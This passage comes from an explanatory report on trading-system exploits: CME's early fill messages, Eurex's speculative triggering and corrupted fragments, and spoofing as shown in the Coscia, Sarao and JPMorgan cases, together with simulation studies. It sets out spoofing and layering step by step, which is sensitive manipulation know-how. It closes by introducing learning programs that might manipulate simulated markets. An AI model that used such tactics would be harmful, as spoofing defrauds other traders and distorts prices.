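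Elsewhere the SEC expects that locked markets could be the normal result of competition in some stocks, and this seems more plausible. A maker who bids $10.00 when the offer is also $10.00 earns nothing from the spread but still collects a rebate, which may be enough to make the trade worthwhile. With a fee of 0.3 cents a share, a taker in a locked market would pay 0.3 cents a share relative to the midpoint, compared with 0.8 cents when the spread is one cent. The lower fee cap that the SEC adopted in 2024 would leave makers a smaller rebate and probably make locked markets less common.

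The SEC also says that Rule 611 contributes to the race for speed by spreading quotes over many exchanges. In the model of Budish and colleagues, however, firms race to trade against stale quotes even when there is only one order book. Repealing the rule might reduce the number of exchanges on which firms race, but they would still have a reason to race.

### The case for keeping the rules

The 2005 argument for banning locked markets still has some merit. A seller already offering shares at $10.01 was willing to trade at that price first. If locked markets were legal, a buyer willing to pay $10.01 could post a bid on another exchange to earn a rebate instead of buying from that seller, who would have to keep waiting. R. T. Leuchtkafer, who has written to the SEC about market structure, and the Healthy Markets Association, an advocacy group, both want to keep the ban.

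Crossed markets worry more people than locked ones do. An executive at the fund manager T. Rowe Price supported locked markets but warned that without limits on fees, traders might cross the market on purpose. His concern is justified, because high fees could let a cross last by making it unprofitable to clear. If a stock had a half-cent tick and the fee cap stayed at 0.3 cents a share, a trader who cleared a half-cent cross would pay 0.6 cents in fees and lose money. With a cap of 0.1 cents, the trader would make 0.3 cents. The Cboe executive warned that rarely traded stocks might stay crossed all day because nobody was watching them. Crossed quotes also make it harder to judge whether a broker got a customer a good price. The SEC's proposal includes an alternative that would allow locked markets but keep the ban on crossed ones.

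Defenders of Rule 611 say that investors need a guarantee of the best displayed price. The SEC replies that brokers already have a duty to seek the best terms for their customers and that routing software makes this easy. Its staff compared normal trading hours with the early and late sessions, when Rule 611 does not apply. In ordinary stocks, the rate of trades at prices worse than those displayed on another exchange was 0.3 percent in normal hours, 0.5 percent before the market opened and 0.4 percent after it closed. This comparison is weak evidence because some firms behave as if the rule applied all day, as Joe Mecane of Citadel told the SEC his firm does.

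A second, more useful staff analysis looked at quotes for fewer shares than the standard minimum, which Rule 611 does not protect. Among trades of 5 to 40 shares, 1 to 4 percent of those on exchanges and 11 to 19 percent of those off exchanges took place at a worse price than one of these quotes. The rates fell as trades got larger, and the money involved was less than one basis point of the value traded. So the rule probably prevents some bad prices, mostly off exchanges, but its repeal might cost the average investor very little.

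The public had 60 days to comment after the proposal's publication, which was scheduled for June 17. Even if the SEC adopts the repeal, locked markets will not become legal everywhere at once. Rule 610(e) requires exchanges to have their own rules against locked markets, and all 20 approved stock exchanges and FINRA have adopted them. Those rules will stay in force, and Hide Not Slide can stay in use, until the exchanges file changes with the SEC.

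## Early fill messages at CME and corrupted packets at Eurex

Direct Edge deliberately built Hide Not Slide, although its filed rules did not describe it. At two futures exchanges, CME in Chicago and Eurex in Germany, fast firms profited from side effects of the exchange's computers and network. An exchange's implementation of its rules is what its machines do in practice, including the sequence and timing of their messages. A trader can find an exploitable rule by reading it, but usually has to measure the system to find an exploitable side effect of the implementation.

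### Two reports of one trade

CME sends private confirmations, called fill messages, to the buyer and seller in each trade, and it reports the trade on a public data feed. *High-Speed Traders Exploit Loophole* (Patterson, Strasburg and Pleven, 2013), a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the private message often arrived one to ten milliseconds before the public one.

In one example, crude oil trades at $90 and a firm posts an offer at $90.03 and a bid at $89.97, for one contract each. If the offer trades, the firm knows the price has just risen and can buy before the public feed reports the move. It can also buy a related contract at Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), whose computers were about 33 miles away, a distance a signal covers in about 200 microseconds. The table assumes a lead of two milliseconds and ignores computers' reaction time.

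| Milliseconds after the trade | Firm whose offer traded | Other fast firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Receives its fill message and sends orders to buy | Know nothing yet |
| 0.3 | Its order reaches ICE and buys at the old price | Know nothing yet |
| 2.1 | Already holds its position | See the trade on the public feed and send orders |
| 2.3 | No further action | Their orders reach ICE, too late for the old price |

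A crude oil contract covers 1,000 barrels. If the price settles at $90.10, the firm loses $70 on the contract it sold at $90.03. If it has meanwhile bought ten contracts at $90.04, it gains $600 on those. The $70 loss is ordinary adverse selection, but this firm accepts it to get the information. At CME, only the parties to the trade had that information for those two milliseconds, whereas the news in the race between Chicago and New York was public from the start.

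### What CME knew

An official at Jump Trading, a Chicago high-frequency firm, told the *Journal* that sophisticated traders had known about the delay for years and had built it into their strategies. Other firms did not know about it or lacked the technology to use it. One Chicago firm compared its fill messages with the public feed for two weeks around New Year 2013, covering thousands of trades. The public report came, on average, 1.1 milliseconds after the fill message in gold futures, 2.4 in silver and 4.1 in soybeans.

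CME knew about the delay before the article appeared. WatersTechnology's *CME Upgrade Targets Latency Variation* describes an upgrade meant to make the time between handling an order and publishing the trade more consistent. *Taking Variability Out of Velocity* (Flanagan, 2012) reports that CME carried out the first phase between August and October 2012, so the Chicago firm's measurements show that a gap of milliseconds remained afterward. Yet in March 2012, CME had told its regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), that market data went to all participants "simultaneously," which may have been the intended design but was not how the system worked.

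On the day the article appeared, CME Group (2013) acknowledged that customers sometimes received confirmations a few milliseconds early. It said the delays were inconsistent and varied between products, and that it aimed to bring the variability as close to zero as possible. It had already upgraded the hardware that matches orders and promised further changes that year. The CFTC told the *Journal* that it was not currently focusing on the delay.

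Trading firms mostly defended the gap. According to people familiar with the two firms' views, DRW considered it a fact of life, open to anyone who built a good enough system, and Virtu thought it helped market makers control their risk and post more quotes. Virtu's argument has some merit, since a market maker that learns of its own trade early can hedge sooner. But the market maker would keep most of that benefit if everyone else learned of the trade at the same moment. Pete Kyle, a finance professor who had advised the CFTC, compared the practice to a tax on other traders.

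The Principal Traders Group, a trade group for these firms, called the gap "an inherent feature of all markets" (FIA, 2013). Some gap is inevitable, but an exchange can choose which message leaves first. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) explains that its system, which Eurex uses, is designed to publish to the public feed first. In a February 2025 sample, the public report of a futures trade preceded the private one by a median of 7.5 microseconds.

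### Orders meant to lose money

CME's upgrades seem to have worked for a while. Gulf Times' *CME upgrade soothes critics who viewed prior system as unfair* describes the early notices as a flaw that an upgrade had removed more than two years earlier. The article is about a different flaw, which was that some connections to CME were noticeably faster than others. A firm with many connections could test them and trade through the fastest, until CME redesigned the network to make them equally fast.

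Traders told the *Journal* that the early notices were back by February 2018 (MarketWatch's *CME loophole again being exploited by high-frequency traders*). John Michael Huth, chief operating officer of the trading firm Quantlab, gave the fullest explanation in RealClearMarkets' *A Clear Market Fairness Issue Requires a Clear, Collective Response* (2018). Fill messages for orders near the front of the line arrived well before the public report, and those for orders far back arrived after it. Firms therefore placed small "canary orders" along the line, expecting to lose money on them.

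Several canaries probably reveal more than one does. A canary at the front of the line trades even when someone sells only one contract, which is little evidence of where the price is going. If a firm has two contracts in line, one at the front and one farther back with 100 other contracts between them, and both trade at once, it knows that someone has sold at least 102 contracts. Huth wrote that firms used such information from the S&P 500 future to trade other index futures and the funds that track the same indexes, including SPY.

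He proposed a rule that every fill message must go out after the public report, whatever the order's place in line. If the public report were only faster on average, traders at the front of the line could still learn of a trade before the public. He also alleged that CME had quietly let the practice return and might be reluctant to upset its largest customers. However, his firm competed with the ones he criticized, and an unintended effect of a later software change would explain the return equally well.

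A year later, CME began combining its fill messages to send fewer of them. In *Consolidated iLink Fill Messages* (2019), CME Group said it expected public trade reports to go out up to 80 microseconds sooner. This suggests that the public reports had been waiting for the private messages, which would also explain why traders at the front of the queue heard first. Eighty microseconds is small compared with the delays of 2013, but longer than the margin that decided the typical London race.

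In Eurodollar futures, which are bets on interest rates, the firm with the largest quote got a tiny head start over the firm with the next largest, according to Daily Maverick (2019). The firm Emergent adjusted its programs to keep its quote the largest, and a rival did the same. If Emergent offered 2,000 contracts, the rival offered 2,010 a split second later. The two programs raised their quotes to the maximum size, dropped back and started again, several times a second. In October 2019 CME introduced fines of $10,000 for firms that sent too many messages and said it would disconnect repeat offenders.

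That cycle came from two programs reacting to each other, and probably neither firm wanted it. But people had noticed the head start and written the instruction to quote the most. The canary orders were deliberate too. A program searching a firm's records for anything that predicts prices could plausibly have found the early fill messages, but the traders who described the practice had found it themselves.

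Trading on CME's early messages is clearly an unintended strategy, since CME said that everyone received the data at the same time and repeatedly changed its systems to reduce the gap. It is less clear whether the gap is gone. Maciejewski found in 2026 that CME's public feed for Nasdaq-100 futures sends at most one packet every 7.5 microseconds, and that its delay grows about tenfold when trading comes in bursts. Early notice would be most valuable during those bursts, but these figures cover only the public feed and do not show when the private messages arrive.

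### Starting an order before reading the news

At Eurex, firms gained time by starting to send an order before they had finished reading the market data that might justify it, a practice the exchange calls speculative triggering. Data arrive one bit at a time, and on a 10-gigabit-per-second connection each byte takes 0.8 nanoseconds. The first bytes show only that something has happened. The next ones identify the product group and message type, and the price and quantity may not arrive until 100 nanoseconds after the first byte.

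On Eurex, a firm can gain an advantage by starting to send an order before it has read the price. The switches that receive orders begin forwarding a message before all of it has arrived, and the message whose first bytes arrive earliest gets the path to the next switch. A firm can therefore send the beginning of an order immediately and fill in the rest as it reads the market data. If the data don't warrant an order, the firm has to get rid of a message it has already begun to send.

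At first, firms sent many messages to the exchange purely to reserve a place, which put a heavy load on the trading system. Eurex (2020) announced measures "to confine speculative triggering," which took effect that July. Eurex began marking its market data near the front of each packet so that a fast reader could tell early whether a trade had occurred or the spread had changed. It also created a discard address. If a firm decides it no longer wants an order while still sending it, the firm can change the destination to this address, and the first switch discards the message. The number of messages reaching the matching computers fell significantly, and firms' use of the discard address has grown steadily since.

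Speculative triggering, like Hide Not Slide, began as a practice that suited a few fast firms and became one that the exchange openly supported. The later dispute was about firms that allegedly started even earlier, before the market data had arrived.

### Mosaic's complaint

Every Ethernet message starts with the same eight bytes, which only announce that a message is coming, so a firm can send them without knowing what will follow. Mosaic Finance, a trading firm in Paris, alleged that some rivals sent these openings continuously, completing the current one into an order when market data arrived and otherwise abandoning it as a fragment. Celent, a research firm, compared this to a game-show contestant who keeps a hand on the buzzer with no obligation to answer.

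At 0.8 nanoseconds a byte, the eight bytes take 6.4 nanoseconds, which matches the largest gain in Mosaic's laboratory tests. Mosaic also gave a figure of 3.2 nanoseconds, or four bytes, which is about the time light takes to travel one meter. Even a gain this small can decide a race. Deutsche Börse reported in a 2025 presentation that about ten participants had fastest reactions within some 43 nanoseconds of the minimum its system allows, and that a message more than three nanoseconds behind another on the same switch never overtook it.

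Mosaic tried the method itself in ten trading sessions in April and May 2024. Its share of races won in futures on the German DAX index rose from 7 to 28 percent, according to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates*, which draws on a court document. Mosaic estimated from this that it was losing €75 million a year in revenue. The test supports the claim that the method works, but Mosaic has an interest in the dispute and extrapolated the total from one product. The total also depends on how many other firms use the method, since the gain would shrink if they all did.

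Eurex limited each connection to 30,000 Ethernet frames a second, and a frame is a complete message. Mosaic said its rivals sent millions of fragments a second over three connections each, and that Eurex's monitoring equipment did not count them. Mosaic argued that this broke the limit and a requirement to use network protocols in an orderly way. A laboratory at the University of New Hampshire gave Mosaic an opinion that the fragments did not comply with the Ethernet standard.

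Eurex replied that it permitted what it called advanced speculative triggering and had detected no irregular activity. It argued that the limit did not cover the bytes before a frame because they were not a frame. According to Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*, Eurex also maintained that firms were compliant as long as its monitoring raised no alarm. CST stands for corrupted speculative triggering, Mosaic's name for the practice. Eurex's position blurs the distinction between rules and implementation, because the limit then covers only what the monitoring equipment can count, and Mosaic complained that the equipment could not count the fragments.

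A state authority in Hesse, Germany, supervises Eurex. Mosaic went to court to make it intervene, and in December 2024 the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled that the firm had no standing, because the law requires the supervisor to act only in the public interest. The court did not decide whether the allegations were true. In February 2025 Mosaic complained to the European Securities and Markets Authority, which confirmed receiving the complaint but declined to comment to Global Trading. In January 2026 Mosaic publicly accused the Hesse authority of failing to supervise Eurex.

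### Counting the fragments

In December 2025 Eurex changed the limit of 30,000 a second so that, from April 20, 2026, it would cover every pattern that opens a message, whether or not a complete message followed. Eurex (2025) stated that it had allowed firms to send custom signal patterns to save time and had not set a specific limit on them. It also banned sending packets in any way intended to bypass the limit. It attributed the change to new monitoring equipment that could observe the network more precisely.

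Market participants told Global Trading that this amounted to a ban. Eurex denied it, saying that advanced speculative triggering was still allowed and that it was only clarifying how it enforced existing limits. Both descriptions can be accurate. A firm that sends 30,000 openings a second, each lasting 6.4 nanoseconds, has one under way only about 0.02 percent of the time. Covering every moment would take more than 150 million a second. The limit therefore makes the method almost worthless unless the firm can predict when market data will arrive. A firm that waits for the first bit of data before starting an order needs far fewer messages and can continue as before.

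Eurex knew about speculative triggering by 2020 and permitted custom patterns before limiting them, but it never accepted Mosaic's account of how rivals used them. Mosaic made the practice public, and Mondo Visione's *Mosaic Finance vs. Eurex* (2025) reports Mosaic's claim that the problem had lasted three years. It is unknown who first thought of the practice, but it requires specialized hardware and close knowledge of the network, which suggests that engineers devised it.

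Global Trading reported in early 2026 that other exchanges, including NYSE, the Hong Kong exchange and Cboe, had since clarified that they prohibit the corrupted version. Cboe proposed a broader rule against disruptive trading, which lists intentionally sending malformed data among 11 examples of forbidden conduct, according to PolicyRisk. The SEC suspended the rule in March 2026 and opened proceedings on whether to approve it.

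SIFMA and the Principal Traders Group objected to the scope and clarity of Cboe's proposed disruptive trading rule and warned of unintended consequences, while Cboe largely defended it (Katten's *Cboe Defends Proposed Disruptive Trading Rule in Response to Industry Pushback*). The rule could cover tricks that nobody has thought of yet, but firms would have to guess what it forbids. Eurex's numerical limit is easier to obey, though it covers only what the exchange's equipment can count.

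## Michael Coscia's spoofing program

A spoofer profits from how other traders' programs react to the order book, whereas the firms at CME and Eurex profited from how the exchanges' own machines behaved. The spoofer posts orders it intends to cancel, other programs treat them as real supply or demand, and the spoofer trades with those programs at the distorted price. In 2011 Michael Coscia, the founder of a small New Jersey firm called Panther Energy Trading, used a program to do this tens of thousands of times in ten weeks. He became the first trader convicted under a ban that Congress had passed in 2010, and the court record shows unusually clearly where his strategy came from.

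### Why false orders move prices

When the orders in a book are genuine, they help traders forecast the next price change. Suppose 300 shares are waiting at the best bid and 100 at the best offer, and market orders to buy or sell 100 shares are equally likely. One purchase uses up the offer, and the price rises. Using up the bid takes three sales in a row, which happens one time in eight. If nobody adds or cancels orders, the next price change is therefore upward seven times in eight. In practice, traders do add and cancel orders, so the forecast is weaker, but many fast firms still base trades on the imbalance between posted buy and sell orders.

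Now suppose that 200 of the 300 shares at the bid belong to someone who will cancel them before they can trade. The true chance of a rise is one in two, but a program that reads the book still estimates seven in eight. Only traders who look at the book can be fooled this way, but *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) quotes the CFTC as saying that many traders "consider the total relative number of bid and ask offers" when they decide what to do.

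In this invented cycle, Z is the spoofer, the best honest bid is $9.99 for 500 shares, and the best honest offer is $10.02 for 400 shares.

| Step | What happens | Shares bid | Shares offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z posts a real offer of 100 shares at $10.01 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | Z posts false bids for 1,000 shares at $9.98 and 1,000 at $9.97 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 3 | A program expects a rise and buys Z's 100 shares at $10.01 | 2,500 | 400 |
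| 4 | Z cancels the false bids | 500 | 400 |
| 5 | Z posts a real bid for 100 shares at $10.00 and false offers of 1,000 at $10.03 and 1,000 at $10.04 | 600 | 2,400 |
| 6 | Another program expects a fall and sells Z 100 shares at $10.00 | 500 | 2,400 |
| 7 | Z cancels the false offers | 500 | 400 |

Z ends with no position and a profit of $1. This is layering because Z had false orders at two prices at the same time. If they had all been at one price, it would have been plain spoofing.

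Z's two real orders look like a market maker's quotes, and Z earns the spread between them as a maker would. But while an ordinary maker risks trading with takers who know more than it does, Z attracts takers who know less because it has just misinformed them.

The danger for Z is that somebody believes the false bids and trades against them. If a large seller sold 2,500 shares during step 2, Z would own 2,000 shares it did not want. If the price then settled at $9.95, Z would lose $50, which is the profit from 50 cycles. A spoofer therefore needs to cancel quickly, and a program can do that faster than a person.

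### What Coscia asked for

Judge Kenneth Ripple's opinion for the federal appeals court in Chicago, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), describes the trial evidence. Coscia began the trading in August 2011. His small orders could be for as few as five futures contracts, and his large orders on the other side of the book could be for 50 or more.

In one cycle in copper futures, Coscia offered five contracts at 32755 ($3.2755 a pound), which was above the market price. He then posted large bids at 32740, 32745 and 32750, and somebody bought his five contracts. Next he bid 32750 for five contracts and posted offers totaling 184 contracts, first at 32770 and then at 32765. Somebody sold him five at 32750, and he canceled his remaining orders. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second.

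Coscia gained one tick, or 0.05 cents a pound. (The testimony in the opinion gives a much smaller figure, apparently by mistake.) Each copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so he made $62.50 before fees on five contracts. To make the second half of that trade, he briefly offered to sell about $15 million worth of copper. According to the opinion, his total profit was $1.4 million. At $62.50 a cycle, that would take about 22,400 cycles, which fits the evidence that he repeated the process tens of thousands of times and placed more than 450,000 large orders.

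Coscia had two programs built for this, called Flash Trader and Quote Trader. Their designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. Park understood this as a wish to make other firms' algorithms react. The programs canceled the large orders in any of three circumstances:

- a set time had passed, usually measured in milliseconds
- somebody had filled part of a large order
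- the small order had traded completely

When the CFTC asked how he got the idea, Coscia said he had watched the screen for a long time and noticed that more trading took place when one side of the book was larger than the other. He then thought of a way to use the pattern and told a programmer what to build. The software made it possible to run the sequence in two-thirds of a second. There is no evidence in the record that it searched for anything or changed its own rules.

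Spoofing also fits the definition of an unintended strategy because it uses two exchange features to mislead traders, which neither was designed to do. Exchanges let traders cancel orders so that makers can withdraw outdated quotes, and they publish the book so that people can see real supply and demand.

### The trial

A grand jury indicted Coscia in October 2014. In November 2015, after a seven-day trial, a jury found him guilty of six counts of commodities fraud and six of spoofing, Law360 (2017) reported. The judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

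Park's testimony about the design was the most direct evidence. The exchanges' records showed that the programs had worked as designed.

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Filled at CME | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Filled at Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | about 52% of his small orders |
| Stayed in the book longer than a second | 0.57% | 65% of other fast traders' large orders |

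A compliance director at Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally use one order size and cancel at one rate. Coscia was the only trader the director's team had looked at in that period who used two sizes with completely different cancellation rates. Coscia's average order was about 16 times as large as his average trade, while the ratio for other traders ranged from 0.9 to 2.6.

Coscia argued that the large orders were real because anybody could have traded against them while they stood. Some people did trade against them. When asked why his programs protected the large orders from being filled but not the small ones, he first said that this was just how the programmer had written it. At trial he said that the large orders were riskier and that he had thought this was common sense.

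### The ban and the test of intent

The 2010 ban is part of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. It prohibits conduct on a futures exchange that is, resembles or is commonly known to traders as "spoofing," a term followed by the parenthetical explanation "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution." The legislative history contains almost no further explanation.

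Coscia argued on appeal that the ban on spoofing was too vague to be a criminal law. He said that Congress had put "spoofing" in quotation marks because it wrongly believed the industry had an agreed definition, and that the text in parentheses only gave an example. He also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders, so the law gave prosecutors no way to tell his cancellations from anyone else's.

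In August 2017 the three judges unanimously rejected the appeal. According to Cleary Gottlieb (2017), a law firm, this was the first time a federal appeals court had given guidance on the scope of the ban. The judges read the words in parentheses as the definition of spoofing. They held that a prosecutor must prove that the trader already intended to cancel the order when placing it, so the ban does not cover traders who cancel because something has changed. They contrasted Coscia's large orders with fill-or-kill orders, which traders want to execute but which are canceled unless they trade in full immediately.

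Honest traders cancel so many orders that a high cancellation rate is weak evidence of spoofing. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the 2017 paper, cites a study in which traders canceled 95 percent of limit orders on Nasdaq and the median order lasted less than a second. If an honest firm cancels 95 of every 100 orders and a spoofer cancels 99, a single canceled order does little to show which of them placed it.

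The distinction between always canceling and canceling under some conditions is also less clear than the ruling suggests, because both Coscia's program and a market maker's cancel under certain conditions. Coscia's program stands out because it canceled when a fill began, whereas a market maker cancels when the price has moved or its risk has grown, and is otherwise glad to trade. One practical test is therefore whether the trader wants a fill while the order is in the book.

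In futures markets that allocate trades in proportion to order size, some traders post oversized orders to get a larger share. They want to trade the first part of each order but must plan to cancel most of it. A court might well accept their reason, but the wording of the spoofing ban does not clearly protect them.

Intent was easier to prove in Coscia's case because his programmer could tell the jury what Coscia had instructed him to do. Without such a witness, prosecutors have to infer intent from trading patterns. The intent test would be even harder to apply to a program that had learned to spoof without anyone asking it to.

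### Sarao and JPMorgan

Navinder Singh Sarao traded S&P 500 futures from his parents' house in west London. In April 2015 the US Justice Department charged him with 22 counts, including fraud and manipulation, and he later pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. The charges attracted attention because they covered May 6, 2010, the day of the flash crash, when US stock indexes suddenly lost about a trillion dollars in value and quickly recovered. According to the charges, Sarao's program placed orders before the crash to sell about $200 million worth of futures, and changed or replaced them 19,000 times before canceling them.

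The CFTC held Sarao responsible for a large imbalance in the order book during the 2010 Flash Crash. Wang and Wellman note that a 2016 study by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin casts doubt on whether he caused the crash. The regulators' 2010 report had emphasized one fund manager's automated sale of about $4.1 billion in futures, roughly 20 times the value of Sarao's orders. His false offers probably made an unstable market somewhat worse, but the crash probably would have happened without them.

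The Justice Department said that traders on JPMorgan's precious metals desk carried out thousands of deceptive sequences between May 2008 and August 2016. Coscia's program ran more than that in ten weeks, which suggests how much automation increased the pace. In September 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to settle US charges of spoofing in metals and Treasury markets.

In August 2022 a jury convicted Michael Nowak, the former head of JPMorgan's precious metals desk, and Gregg Smith, its top gold trader, of fraud, attempted price manipulation and spoofing. The jury acquitted them of racketeering, a charge that prosecutors rarely use in such cases, as Stellmach, Kumar and colleagues (2022) noted in *Two Former JPMorgan Precious Metals Traders Convicted in Spoofing Scheme*.

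On appeal, Nowak, Smith and a third former trader argued that spoofing is not fraud, because a buyer who pays $10.01 for a share or a contract receives exactly that, and the spoofer has not lied about what it is. The Chicago appeals court rejected this argument in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former JPMorgan Traders' Spoofing Convictions Affirmed on Appeal* (2025). The law firm Quinn Emanuel points out that the decision leaves trial judges almost free to refuse to tell juries that good faith is a defense to fraud, which matters in trials that depend on what a trader was thinking.

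### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The CFTC now has less capacity to pursue such cases. According to Paul, Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement* (2026), the agency merged nine specialized enforcement task forces into two during 2025 and returned to what it called basics, meaning fraud, manipulation and harm to small investors. Paul, Weiss adds that five commissioners left that year, and in February 2026 the chairman was the only member of the five-seat commission.

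Spoofing has nevertheless remained a priority, while cases about firms' internal compliance have become less of one (Futures and Derivatives Law Report, 2025). In September 2025, a Colorado trader and his firm agreed to pay $200,000 over spoofing in stock index futures. The CFTC alleged that his false orders covered five times as many contracts as his real ones (Banares, *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader for Futures Spoofing on CME*, 2025). Three months later, the CFTC dropped a spoofing case against an energy trading firm and its chief executive, and it cannot sue them again over the same conduct (A&O Shearman, *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm*, 2025).

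In May 2026 a New York trader settled with the CFTC for $200,000 and a one-month trading ban, without admitting the allegations, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026). In conduct dating from 2019, he allegedly posted false orders mainly in one Treasury bond future and made real trades in related futures and in the bonds themselves, on about 50 occasions (Orrick's *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged 'spoofing' in Treasury futures market* (2026)). Spoofing across related products works because other traders keep their prices in line, as they do with ES and SPY. It is also harder to spot because the false and real orders are in different books.

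Two stock market cases followed. In August 2026 a Las Vegas trader agreed to pay the SEC $1.5 million over a four-year scheme that had made more than $1.1 million (Price, 2026, *Nev. Trader To Pay SEC $1.5M To End Spoofing Claims*). If the $1.5 million includes the return of his profits, the penalty was only about $0.4 million. A trader who cared only about money would then profit on average unless the chance of being caught was above 73 percent. Prison changes that calculation, and *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison for extensive market spoofing* (Appel, 2026) reported such a case in June.

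Exchanges handle many smaller cases. Spoofing was the most common violation in CME's disciplinary notices from 2018 to 2024, with 204 instances across 846 notices. The median fine for all violations was $40,000 (Cornerstone Research's *Trends in CME Disciplinary Notices*). According to NexusFi, a traders' forum, a trader who made $1,390 by layering orders in a metals market paid a $30,000 fine in early 2026, gave up the profit and lost access to CME's markets for ten business days.

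### Simulating a market with a spoofer

Wang and Wellman, then both at the University of Michigan, simulated a market to study who gains and loses from spoofing. The simulation has 28 or 65 ordinary traders and runs for 10,000 time steps. The share's true value fluctuates around a long-run average. About once every 200 steps, each trader receives a rough estimate of the true value, cancels any earlier order and posts a new one to buy or sell one share.

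The traders choose between two kinds of strategy. One kind, called zero intelligence, ignores the order book. The trader takes its own estimate of the value and asks for a random profit margin. The other kind, heuristic belief learning, uses recent orders and trades to estimate the chance that an order at each price will trade. For a buyer considering price *P*, the estimate is

*f*(*P*) = (*T* + *A*) / (*T* + *A* + *R*)

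where *T* is the number of recent bids at *P* or lower that traded, *A* the number of offers at *P* or lower, and *R* the number of bids at *P* or higher that failed to trade. The buyer then picks the price that maximizes its profit per unit multiplied by *f*.

Suppose a buyer thinks the share is worth $10.05. Recent orders give *T* + *A* = 8 and *R* = 2 at $10.00, so *f* is 80 percent and a bid there earns an expected 4 cents. At $10.02, *f* is 90 percent and a bid earns an expected 2.7 cents, so the buyer bids $10.00. A spoofer then repeatedly posts and cancels large bids at $10.00, which add the equivalent of eight failed bids. At $10.00, *f* falls to 8/18, or 44 percent, and the expected profit falls to 2.2 cents. The expected profit at $10.02 is still 2.7 cents, because the false bids were lower. The buyer therefore raises its bid to $10.02, although the share is worth no more than before.

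Without a spoofer, at least some traders ended up reading the order book in most versions of the market. Prices were then generally closer to the true value, and traders as a group gained more from trading than when nobody could read the book. In the two exceptions, which both had 28 traders and large swings in value, everyone ignored the book.

Wang and Wellman then added a spoofer that kept a false bid for 200 units one tick below the best bid. Prices rose in every version that had book readers. They rose more with 28 traders than with 65, and the rise tended to grow where readers were in the majority, because readers took each other's higher bids as confirmation.

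| | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Change in book readers' total gains | −184 | −238 |
| Change in total gains of those who ignore the book | +19 | +40 |
| Net change | −165 | −198 |
| Net change as a share of the largest possible gains from trade | −0.9% | −0.5% |

Traders who ignored the order book gained a little because they sometimes sold at inflated prices to traders who read it. When the researchers let everyone choose a strategy again, fewer traders read the book, but in most versions some still did. Reading it remained worthwhile for them despite the spoofing, so they could still be deceived.

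Spoofing added little to the spoofer's own profit. The researchers compared a trader that bought a unit cheaply, waited 1,000 steps and sold it with one that spent the wait spoofing. Spoofing raised the average profit from 201.8 to 206.1 with 28 traders, and from 46.3 to 50.5 with 65. These gains of about 4 aren't directly comparable with the traders' much larger losses, which come from a different experiment. The spoofer in that experiment posted false bids for nine-tenths of the session, while the one whose profit was measured traded a single unit.

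The model favors the spoofer by assuming that it reacts instantly and that its false orders never trade. It also has no regulator. These assumptions make the model a poor guide to how much real spoofers earn, but they matter less for the finding that only traders who use the order book can be misled. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) found a similar pattern in another simulator, where spoofing harmed the traders that forecast from order-book imbalance. Larger false orders did more harm, up to a limit.

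Wang and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the exchange hides the best one, two or four prices on each side of the book, so the spoofer has to post its false bids farther from the best bid. Hiding one or two levels greatly reduced the distortion and usually left enough information for traders to keep using the book. Hiding four often led them to stop using it, and prices became less accurate where the true value moved a lot.

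### Who pays for spoofing

Coscia's sentence depended partly on how much his victims lost. The judge estimated the loss from Coscia's $1.4 million gain, because tracing thousands of anonymous trades would have been impractical. Coscia objected that a trader who loses on one futures contract may gain on a later sale or on an opposite position elsewhere. The appeals court answered that anyone who traded with his small orders got a worse price than they otherwise would have, whatever they earned afterward. That seems right for each trade, but $1.4 million could be too low as a total, because misled traders also trade with each other at distorted prices. Some of those losses are gains for other traders, as in the simulation.

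The known victims were professionals at sophisticated trading firms. A witness from Citadel said his firm lost $480 to Coscia in 400 milliseconds, one from Teza Technologies said he lost $10,000 in an hour, and Alexander Gerko of XTX Markets estimated his firm's losses in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Some critics accuse such firms of reading the order book to detect what ordinary investors are about to buy and trading ahead of them. On that view, a spoofer mostly takes money from firms that were trying to take it from ordinary investors, and may even make that practice less attractive.

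This argument has some merit, but it ignores how traders who read the order book benefit everyone else. In the simulations, they made prices more accurate and trading more worthwhile, and spoofing drove some of them out. Witnesses at the trial also described traders leaving the market because of Coscia. Market makers that can't trust the order book will probably quote wider spreads, which raises trading costs for ordinary investors.

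Small investors may also be direct victims in some markets. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Lee, Eom and Park that used account-level records from the Korea Exchange. It found that spoofers there tended to choose volatile shares of small companies whose management disclosed little. Thin markets were also easier to distort in the simulations.

Coscia made about $28,000 in profit per trading day. In 2015, fast firms legally made about £132,000 a day by racing to trade against outdated quotes in 350 London stocks. Because this compares one man with a whole market, it is weak evidence of which practice costs investors more in total. It does suggest that the law treats spoofing more harshly because it is deceptive, not because it is known to cost investors more.

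## Learning programs that manipulate simulated markets

Coscia's programmer could tell a jury what Coscia had asked for, but with reinforcement learning, nobody has to describe a strategy. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts toward the actions that have earned more. For a trading program, the reward is usually profit. Since at least 2015, researchers have used such methods in simulated markets to test whether a program would learn to manipulate prices without being told to.

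How much of a manipulative strategy a program must discover for itself depends heavily on which actions the researchers allow. A program that can choose between "trade" and "spoof" only has to learn that spoofing is profitable, while one that can only post and cancel ordinary orders has to learn how to combine those actions into manipulation.

### Programs that could choose to spoof

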